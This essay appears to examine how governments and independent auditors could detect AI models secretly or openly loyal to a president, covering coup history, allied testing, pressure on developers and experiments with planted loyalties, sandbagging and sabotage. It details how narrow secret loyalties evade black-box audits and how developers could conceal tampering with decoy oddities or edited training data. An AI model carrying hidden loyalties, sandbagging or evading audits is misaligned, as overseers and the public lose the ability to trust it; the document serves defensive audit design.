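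The finding supports sharing control as a defense against some plotters. A general who had secretly made one set of drones loyal to himself would still face other drones that were not. Forethought similarly recommends that military AI come from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It adds that AI systems from competing developers could monitor one another, but not if one project is far ahead of the rest.

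The finding applies poorly to a plot by the incumbent. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's often-used list of coups counts only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, so a president who used loyal AI to stay in office after losing an election would not appear in it as a plotter. Divided forces protect whoever is in power. The ruler usually creates them, picks their commanders and can play them off against each other, so a president who wanted to stay illegally might find a second force very useful.

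Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side without fighting one another, so each unit acts on what it expects the others to do. Agencies asked to approve a president's favoured model might behave the same way. An official who expects the other two to sign gains little by refusing alone, which would make the refusals in the invented example less independent even if nobody overrode them.

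The South Korean colonel who held up the helicopters had a sign-off of this kind, since his command and the special forces answered to the same president. His refusals only delayed the troops, but legislators used the time. A refusal that a leader will eventually override can still matter if somebody outside his control can act during the delay. If an agency refused to sign off on an AI model, outsiders would have to learn of the refusal before they could act.

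### What allied testers do together

An allied government is the obvious candidate for an approver the president cannot dismiss. Britain is the closest example, since UK AISI and CAISI have had a memorandum of understanding since 2024 to share research and test models together. Late that year they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results.

The British government has also shown that it can find flaws in American models by itself. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. UK AISI's larger budget and staff may explain the difference. CAISI may also have told the companies or other agencies about flaws that the documents omit.

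A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members run the same tests on the same model, often in several languages, and compare scores to find out why results differ. Their exercises have covered problems including invented facts, leaks of personal data, fraud and hacking. Testing whether a model favours a particular leader would need the same skills, but a group that works by consensus may be reluctant to use such a test on one of its own members.

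No member has a veto over another's models. The network is a forum for agreeing on methods, and no treaty stands behind it.

UK AISI cannot block a model even in the UK. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, and it has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer finds that it still has more influence than CAISI, because regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre use its work. It has access to unreleased models because American companies allow it.

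UK AISI also answers to its own executive. An American president cannot dismiss its staff, but the British prime minister could ask them to be tactful during trade talks, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. GCHQ works very closely with the NSA. These connections probably make UK AISI better at its job, but they also mean it would be less likely to refuse sign-off if the prime minister needed a favour from Washington. Unless the arrangement is reciprocal, no foreign body checks for models loyal to the prime minister himself.

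### Why a state would resist a foreign veto

A government risks little by letting an ally test a chatbot, but tests of a military model could reveal how the armed forces choose targets, what intelligence the model draws on and which inputs cause it to make mistakes. A foreign tester who found a way to stop a drone from firing would know how to defeat it. Allies also spy on one another, and a tester given access to look for a hidden loyalty in a model could use that access to help plant one. Secrecy rules would exclude most foreigners from this testing anyway.

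An allied government could write the tests, let cleared American staff run them, and see only the results. To show that the armed forces were using the model that had passed, the two governments could use a method that Forethought suggests for detecting tampering. A computer reduces the model's weights to a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters them. The ally could compare fingerprints without seeing the weights. It would still have to trust whoever took the fingerprint of the deployed model, and the method would miss instructions added outside the weights unless the fingerprint covered those too.

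The political obstacle is harder. Voters could reasonably ask why a foreign government should decide what their own army may use. Congress would probably hesitate to give anyone such a veto, and a court might doubt that Congress has the power to do so. Advocates need examples of states that have accepted such a veto.

Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The clause had some effect, since American officials asked for British consent and received it on 4 July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. But Britain agreed readily, so nobody learned whether a refusal would have stopped the bombing. Congress did not hear of the clause until 1947. Senators were angry, and in January 1948 Britain gave up the clause in a new agreement on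 sharing information and uranium.

A later arrangement was harder to ignore. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain kept 60 American Thor nuclear missiles on its soil. British crews controlled the launch and an American officer controlled the warhead, each with a separate key, so neither government could fire a missile just by changing its policy.

Britain could bargain with its scientists and early research in 1943, and with its bases close to the Soviet Union in 1959. When the Americans needed British help less, the written promise disappeared. An ally that wanted a say over American AI would need something comparable to bargain with. Forethought mentions that countries could share influence without a treaty if each hosted part of the supply chain for computing power. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, though withholding them over a suspicious test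 result would be a drastic step.

A president could also leave such an agreement. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether he needed Congress's consent. Leaving would at least be public. A president who ended an agreement on loyalty tests shortly after an ally refused to approve one of his systems would face much more pressure to explain himself than if he quietly replaced the head of an agency.

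Allies can help without a veto over American systems. Many governments buy the same commercial models as the US government. A foreign institute could test one for bias towards American officials, to protect its own country, and advise its government not to buy a model that failed. That would threaten the developer's foreign sales and alert the model's other users. The president could try to prevent such tests by restricting exports of the model, but foreign customers would notice when it stopped working. However, a careful plotter would add a loyalty only to the version that American departments use, and the foreign test would miss it.

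## Auditors outside government, and the executive's hold over developers

University researchers, nonprofits and private firms can buy access to the commercial models that most officials use. The president does not appoint these testers, set their budgets or classify their findings, so they could look for loyalties in the models that a government's own testers have reason to ignore. They would struggle to test a version that only the government uses. A president who could not influence them might also put pressure on the developer instead.

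Dillingham and colleagues, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, say outside audits are the part of their plan that can begin without waiting for Congress. They also want the audits to set a precedent, so that once developers routinely let outsiders test their models, a decision to shut outsiders out would be conspicuous.

Auditors outside government are vulnerable through their funding. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reports that commenters on a government inquiry said auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them. Commenters also reported shortages of qualified people, data and computing power. NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing, which would help with the shortages but make the auditors depend on the executive.

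### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to make auditing firms less financially dependent on the developers they audit. They object that developers now either test their own models or choose the firm that does. The clearinghouse would accredit firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the accredited firms, but they could not shop for a lenient one, and a firm would not lose its next job for reporting bad results. The government would oversee the firms directly, much as an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies.

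Garcia and Siegel Singh expect *Slaughter*, along with a 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, to erode neutral oversight by agencies. They want private firms to do the testing while an agency supervises them. This works well when a developer wants a flattering report, but less well when the president does. After *Slaughter* he could probably dismiss the clearinghouse's head at will. A compliant successor could then withdraw the accreditation of a firm that had found a loyalty in a model, or assign a friendlier firm to the next audit. Congress could limit the damage by requiring the clearinghouse to choose auditors by lot and letting firms challenge the loss of their accreditation in court.

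Another option is to keep the government out of the audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need a track record in red-teaming and strong security. No president could replace the nonprofit's board, but the nonprofit could not require developers to take part. The clearinghouse's fees would also be voluntary, so under either plan a developer that had agreed to plant a loyalty in its model could leave before the next audit.

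Some developers and governments already accept the principle of outside evaluation. Anthropic's policy framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for licensed evaluators and pooled funding, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which advocates such verification. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. The Great American AI Act would have American developers hire licensed auditors, but Transformer points out that they could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

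If accreditation standards did not require auditors to check whom a model serves, a firm could competently audit a loyal model every year without ever looking for that loyalty.

### "They would find it"

Outside audits could also protect developers. If an official asks a company to plant a loyalty in its AI, the company can truthfully answer that auditors would find it. Dillingham and colleagues think that officials who expect this answer would be less likely to ask, and that developers might therefore welcome the audits.

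Whether outside auditors give a developer a financial reason to refuse to build a secretly loyal model depends on how good the auditors are and how much refusing would cost. Suppose refusing would lose the developer $3 billion in business, and being exposed as the maker of such a model would lose it $12 billion. If auditors had a 10 per cent chance of catching the loyalty, agreeing to plant it would have an expected cost of $1.2 billion, less than the cost of refusing. If they had a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $6 billion and refusing would be cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance of detection is 3/12, or 25 per cent.

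If the president could raise the cost of refusing to $9 billion, the auditors would need to catch the loyalty 75 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and they leave out conscience, criminal liability and the risk that engineers resign, all of which favour refusing. The official would also be taking a risk. But a president with enough power over a company can get it to comply despite a fairly good auditor.

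The auditors' chance of detection also depends on how much of a model's internal workings they can examine and whether they can test the version the official wants changed.

### The versions outsiders cannot buy

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it works, based largely on statements from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real work before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. After deployment, Anthropic cannot change the model, shut it down, or see the prompts or the risk score the system gives each one.

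Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer keeps no record of what officials typed or what the model answered. This protects legitimate secrets, but it also means that an outside auditor who suspected a bias in classified work could not get the evidence from the developer. Forethought suggests that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, though the logs would help an auditor only if the auditor were allowed to read them.

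More of the government may also start using government versions of models. In August 2025 Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as civilian departments. Congressional offices that switched to it would no longer be using the model that outsiders test. The two versions behave differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

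An accredited firm with security clearances could test the government versions. But the executive would decide whether to grant those clearances, and it vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company.

A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. An audit of the delivered version would therefore remain valid until the next version arrived, though it would not cover any instructions officials had added around the model.

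### Why press the developer?

An incumbent group that controlled CAISI would still have to worry about audits by universities, foreign institutes and the next administration. If it controlled the developer, it could undermine most of these audits at once, because the developer decides what goes into a model, which version each auditor receives and whether outside auditors get access. The executive has several ways to pressure the developer.

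| Means of pressure | What the executive can do | How far courts check it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop buying, or insist on new terms | Lightly, since agencies may choose their suppliers, though not to punish speech |
| Security approvals and designations | Withhold permission to sell to agencies, or bar a company from military supply chains | Federal courts disagreed in 2026 |
| Export controls | Block foreign access to a model, or withhold licences for chips going to data centres abroad | Very lightly, because Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review |
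| Antitrust | Open investigations, oppose mergers or sue | Closely once a case reaches court, but an investigation alone is costly |
| Defense Production Act | Compel a company to supply goods or services for national defence | Untested against an AI developer's usage rules |

*Slaughter* increased the president's control over antitrust in June 2026. He already had the other means of pressuring developers, and three recent cases show how presidents of both parties have used such power over technology companies.

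### The Biden White House and social media

In 2021, the Biden White House pressured social media platforms over posts about the pandemic. President Biden accused Facebook of "killing people". When cooperation lagged, officials publicly raised the possibility of antitrust scrutiny and of changes to the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

Missouri, Louisiana and several individual users sued in 2022. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from pressing the platforms, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the ban that September. On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on standing in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that officials had caused the removals they complained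 about.

A month earlier the Court had ruled unanimously, in a case the National Rifle Association brought against a New York regulator, that officials may not coerce companies into punishing views the officials dislike. Developers have the same protection, but somebody has to prove the coercion, and that would be harder with an AI model. People could see that their posts had disappeared, but an official who received a slightly slanted summary would have nothing to compare it with, and the developer could say that the slant came from its own training choices.

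The episode shows the executive's leverage over the platforms, but it is poor evidence about their loyalty to the president. The officials mostly wanted to change what the public read about a disease, and the platforms remained free to publish criticism of the president. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, complained in 2024 that officials had pressured his staff for months, but he also wrote that the company had made its own decisions.

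### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

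Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, sent Anthropic's chief executive new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here." Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about them.

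The designation rested on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

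The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government supply chains. It refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, but the broader measures remain unlawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured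 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The September ruling could make it harder for developers to resist a president. Its two-judge majority read the 2018 law to cover "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at restrictions that a contractor states openly. Suppose a developer's contract said its military models would not help a president stay in power after losing an election. If the majority's reading stands, a defence secretary who considered that clause too restrictive could try to exclude the developer because of it.

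The Pentagon also worried about hidden loyalties, but only to the developer. In his memo, Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral views. Lin noted that nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon's own testing would miss such changes. The appeals judges were more receptive to the concern. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A report from an accredited auditor would have given the judges evidence about Claude from outside the two parties. It might not have changed the result, because the majority also relied on the limits Anthropic had openly imposed.

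The case shows that the executive can seriously harm a developer within days, before completing the required paperwork. It also shows that a developer can refuse, stay in business and win in at least one court. The executive's need for the best models also limited its leverage. In April, during the litigation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

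No one has reported that officials asked Anthropic to make Claude favour Trump or his party. The Pentagon's demand was public, and many buyers would want to be able to use a product for any lawful purpose. The demand comes closer to open loyalty if the president decides what is lawful. Under his February 2025 order, he decides that for executive branch employees, though courts could still overrule him.

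### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic took them offline. It restored them on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis of the licensing system that has since emerged. Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

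CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and someone reportedly briefed the center's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Fall then held technical meetings in Washington while the commerce secretary discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. These accounts rely partly on anonymous sources, and a tester's findings may have reached the president in ways that reporters missed.

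If the reporting is right, the executive withdrew a company's best products and then allowed them back without basing either decision on an auditor's report. This is discouraging for loyalty audits, because a president could punish a developer whose model the auditors had cleared, or leave a model on the market after they had found it loyal to the president. Outside auditors would have had even less influence over these decisions than CAISI, though they could have published what they found.

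The reported motive was security, and no account mentions a demand to change how the models treat the president. But Axios described the controls as effectively creating a licensing regime that could reach other companies. Other developers saw Anthropic quickly lose its two best products for nearly three weeks. They might try harder to anticipate what the White House wants, and an investigator would find no order to explain their behavior.

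### Choosing a more willing supplier

A president may not have to coerce a developer if another will supply the government. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI's contract may be proper, but the episode shows that the government can still get a strong model when one developer refuses. Auditors could help most here by testing every leading developer in the same way, so that an agency could not escape scrutiny by changing suppliers.

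Staff are another obstacle to government pressure on developers, because planting a loyalty in a model takes skilled people. During the litigation, 38 employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in a court brief, including some who worked for its rivals. Forethought suggests that researchers individually pledge not to work on certain government uses of AI, because they would be hard to replace.

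Auditors could also ask developers about pressure from officials. An accreditation standard might require each developer to list every change to a model's behaviour that officials had requested, and let the auditor question the engineers privately. To hide a request it had agreed to, a company would have to lie in writing, and several of its employees would know. Officials could try to prevent disclosure by classifying the request.

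## What an auditor must be able to see and to suspect

If a developer and the officials who pressured it both keep quiet, an auditor has to find the hidden loyalty by examining the model itself. Her independence would matter little if nobody could do that. Since 2025, researchers have planted hidden aims in models and had people or software look for them, with success rates from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what the auditor can see and whether she knows what to look for.

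### A model loyal to one politician

The experiment closest to this problem is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). They made secretly loyal versions of an open model, Qwen 2.5, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). Each version favoured a particular politician, whom the paper does not name. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged him, even towards violence, in about 70 per cent of test conversations. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. It showed the loyal behaviour in at most one conversation in 40 when the user was not an extremist, and at most one in 100 when he supported somebody else.

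Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways. They asked outright about a secret loyalty, wrote the first words of the model's reply, wrote the first words of what looked like its private notes, gave it raw text to continue outside any chat, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They repeated this with five levels of prior knowledge and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and knowledge level.

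| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| That, and what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one serves | 17% |
| Both whom it serves and what sets it off | Left out of the comparison, since the auditor is only confirming what she knows |

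None of 1,350 answers from the three main models revealed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician's name. With the name, the best result was 5 revealing answers out of 30, from asking the middle-sized model directly. Eight of the fifteen combinations of model and method still produced no revealing answers.

An auditor can do better than a 17 per cent rate suggests, because she can ask more than once. If each answer had a 10 per cent chance of revealing the loyalty, the chance that at least one of 30 independent answers would do so is 96 per cent. But she would have to recognise the revealing answer, and models often invent a loyalty to satisfy a leading question. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across the whole experiment, and only 71 survived a check by hand. The people checking knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not.

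Automated audits did no better. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, a program that holds long conversations with a model and scores them. Unless Petri was given both the politician's name and the trigger, it scored loyal models and untouched ones about the same. When it was given both, loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three loyal models, but the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations. Comparing results for different politicians worked better. On the middle-sized model, a fully informed auditor's questions detected loyalty to the right politician 18 per cent of the time and to four others 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

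The models and samples were small, and the loyalty was unusually narrow. A government assistant that slanted its memos every day would give an auditor far more chances to catch it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) rates systematic political bias as the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. In July 2025, outsiders noticed that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that its developer, xAI, called this unintended.

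### Whom the auditor may suspect

An order not to test an AI for favour towards the president would stop a government tester from putting his name into her questions and comparing the answers. Although she would know who he is, her tests would fall in the rows of the table where detection was zero. She could then truthfully report that she had searched for hidden objectives and found none.

Auditors testing whether an AI is secretly loyal to someone have a short list of names worth checking. Dave Banerjee estimates in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that there are about 25 high-priority principals, including senior American and allied officials, hostile governments and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to a developer's training systems would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

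An auditor who tests 25 names in 20 situations each, with 20 automated conversations per combination, would need 10,000 conversations, which a national testing body could afford. If each of the 500 comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, she should expect about 25 false alarms and would have to retest them. Lamerton and Roger warn that the cost becomes prohibitive as the list of situations grows, and nobody can list every situation in which a loyalty might appear. An auditor using this method therefore needs permission to test the right name, but could still miss the loyalty.

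Swapping the people or groups named in a prompt works better for detecting a broad bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs opposing figures and causes, such as Obama and Reagan, asks a model to argue for and against each, and measures whether its tone and helpfulness match. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes an informal test at a weekend hackathon that used a similar swap on one small model with a planted loyalty. The model denied having any loyalty when asked directly, but it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for another in the same position.

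An auditor can detect even slight favouritism by repeating a test many times. Suppose a fair model would list the president's preferred option first half the time. If the audited model does so 55 per cent of the time, about 800 trials will usually reveal the bias, and at 51 per cent, about 20,000 will. Software can easily run either number of trials.

However, a model may treat two politicians differently without being loyal to either. It may know more about a sitting president than about his rival, or answer differently because he holds the office. Banerjee suggests checking one developer's model against others, because a single plotter is unlikely to have compromised them all. He makes exceptions for a plotter who can compromise every leading developer and for a developer far ahead of its competitors. A president who can press all the American developers through contracts and export licences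 comes closer to the first exception than anyone else on Banerjee's list. Comparison with foreign models would help, though they may have their own biases.

### What deeper access adds

In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the software that scored its answers, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it. This one failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since the fourth team might have been unlucky.

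The largest test since then less clearly supports giving auditors access to a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then studied each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

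With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Its best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. Tools that read the internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that hid their behaviour less well, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly to hide it.

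The investigator often had good evidence but misread it. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a suspicion is easy but thinking of the right one is hard, which is another reason to let auditors start from a list of suspects. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a newer method that also depends on starting with a suspicion, since nobody has yet shown that it works when the auditor has no particular objective in mind.

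Concealment matters at least as much as access. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing program had caught three models that were trying to sabotage Anthropic but had not been taught to hide it, without accusing two harmless ones.

UK AISI has tested whether its own auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its real abilities during tests, and they did poorly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the exercise, which was run with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three remaining models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the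 models further, it judged two of the five correctly.

Harmless oddities in the innocent models, such as too many double negatives, had misled it. The first team had added them on purpose, and a developer hiding a loyalty could do the same. False alarms would also be especially damaging in a loyalty audit. If an auditor wrongly accused three models of serving the president, the White House would have a good reason to ignore the fourth accusation.

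Methods that read a model's internals are improving. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, detected sabotage in a setting where earlier probes had failed. It also describes such methods as having a mixed record compared with simply questioning the model.

Another approach is to compare a model with the version it came from. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by comparing the probabilities the two versions assign to words. An auditor could use this method to compare a government-only model with its commercial counterpart, if the developer supplied both. The comparison would miss a loyalty that both versions shared. Test models with one narrow change may also be unrealistically easy to detect.

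Auditors need tools made by someone other than the suspect. Lamerton and Roger used Anthropic's models as judges, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one as their investigator. That is fine in an experiment, but an auditor examining Claude should not rely on Claude to judge the results. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate, because someone with access to the training process could tamper with the monitor too.

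### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined their models' training data. An AI rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations from one to five for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were planted, and at about 3 per cent, one of three was.

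These numbers are tiny, and they measure how often an alarm was right, not how many planted conversations the reader caught. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about twelve planted conversations, so probably fewer than half of them received the top rating. But one genuine alarm could be enough to start an investigation.

The reader had not been told that it was looking for a loyalty, or whose. Inspecting the data could therefore work even if the auditor's superiors had forbidden her to suspect the incumbent, but an auditor without access to the data cannot use this method. The summary card that OMB tells agencies to request would show none of this.

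The planted conversations were also easy to recognise because they encouraged extremists. Material that described a president's record a little too kindly would look like ordinary political writing. Lamerton and Roger expect that a more sophisticated attacker could make the data look innocent, and a dishonest developer could give auditors an edited version.

Banerjee suggests that developers keep tamper-proof records of their training data. An auditor could then run the data back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, though this would be expensive. He doesn't think a model with a mild preference for one politician would be very dangerous. That may be true of a public chatbot, but it is less convincing for a model that drafts options for most of a government.

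| What the auditor can see | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | A broad tilt, through paired questions | A narrow loyalty with an unknown trigger |
| An earlier or commercial version too | What the developer changed | A loyalty present in both versions |
| Weights and internal activity | Some aims that the model denies | Well-concealed aims, and harmless oddities can mislead |
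| Training data | Planted material, without naming a suspect | Material that looks innocent or that the developer removed |
| Instructions, contracts and logs | Open loyalty | Hidden dispositions |

### Open loyalty and unlawful orders

Open loyalty involves no hidden behaviour, so it needs a different kind of test. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, while secret ones need technical solutions. But public scrutiny requires somebody to be able to read the system's instructions, which may be impossible if the system is classified. An auditor would need the system prompt, the contract and the developer's description of how the model should behave. She would then have to check that the system behaves as those documents require, and test how it responds to an unlawful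 order.

Lawfare has described AI agents that are loyal to their superiors without any legal limit as "AI henchmen". It illustrates the danger with Justice Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a rival. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that AI agents in government should obey their principals only within the law and should rigorously follow its core parts, including core constitutional and criminal law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds a useful distinction between illegal orders and illegal means. A test of whether a system is loyal to the law could use four kinds of instruction:

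1. An order that breaks settled law, such as detaining legislators before a vote or falsifying a record that a court has demanded. The system should refuse whoever gives it.
2. A lawful order that the auditor may dislike, such as drafting a much stricter immigration rule. The system should comply. Without these cases, a system that refused everything would pass.
3. A lawful aim that is easiest to achieve illegally, such as finding the source of a leak by reading journalists' messages without a warrant. The system should use lawful means or stop.
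4. The same order from the outgoing and incoming presidents in a simulated handover. The system should obey only the one in office.

Inside the American executive, the president decides what counts as settled law. An outside auditor could instead rely on the text of statutes and on Supreme Court rulings, and leave out questions on which judges disagree. This would make the test hard to attack as partisan, but a president who wanted more power would probably start with the disputed questions it left out.

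The test would also miss open loyalty that breaks no law, as with the minister's road projects. An auditor could expose that instruction by swapping the districts' voting records and checking whether the ranking changes.

Existing tests give little reason to trust a clause that says a system must obey the law. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put twelve models to work as company purchasing assistants. Financial incentives and demands from managers both produced large failures to follow the rules, and writing the rule into a model's instructions was not enough to make it comply. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is a working test of whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary requests, but it covers only single steps, and a plot to stay in power would take many.

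The pass mark would have to be very high, because a leader can repeat an order. A system that refuses an unlawful instruction 99 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. The auditor should therefore test whether the system still refuses when an order is repeated or reworded. Agencies should also limit retries and make the system report repeated unlawful requests to someone outside the chain of command.

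### Changes after approval

An audit applies only to the system the auditor saw. An official can add a sentence to the system prompt in a minute, and a developer may replace the model within months. Banerjee also warns that someone with access to the deployment servers could swap the approved model for another. Someone could also adjust a model's choice of words as it runs, without changing its weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) analyses this possibility but offers no evidence that any major provider does it. It argues that an auditor cannot, in general, tell from answers alone whether a slant comes from the model or from something added around it. An auditor with a reference copy of the model could compare its answers with the live system's and see whether the differences cluster around political subjects.

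Banerjee recommends a signed record of how each model was made and regular checks that the deployed weights still match the approved ones. The digital fingerprint Forethought suggests would work for those checks if it also covered the instructions and any run-time adjustments.

But agencies have good reasons to edit their instructions often, and a full audit after each edit would be unworkable. The British exercise took 240 person-hours for five models and still misjudged most of them. A sensible rule would require agencies to log every change, automatically rerun the paired questions and unlawful orders after each one, and commission a full audit for each new model. The auditor should choose the automatic tests and keep some secret, so that nobody could adjust the system to pass.

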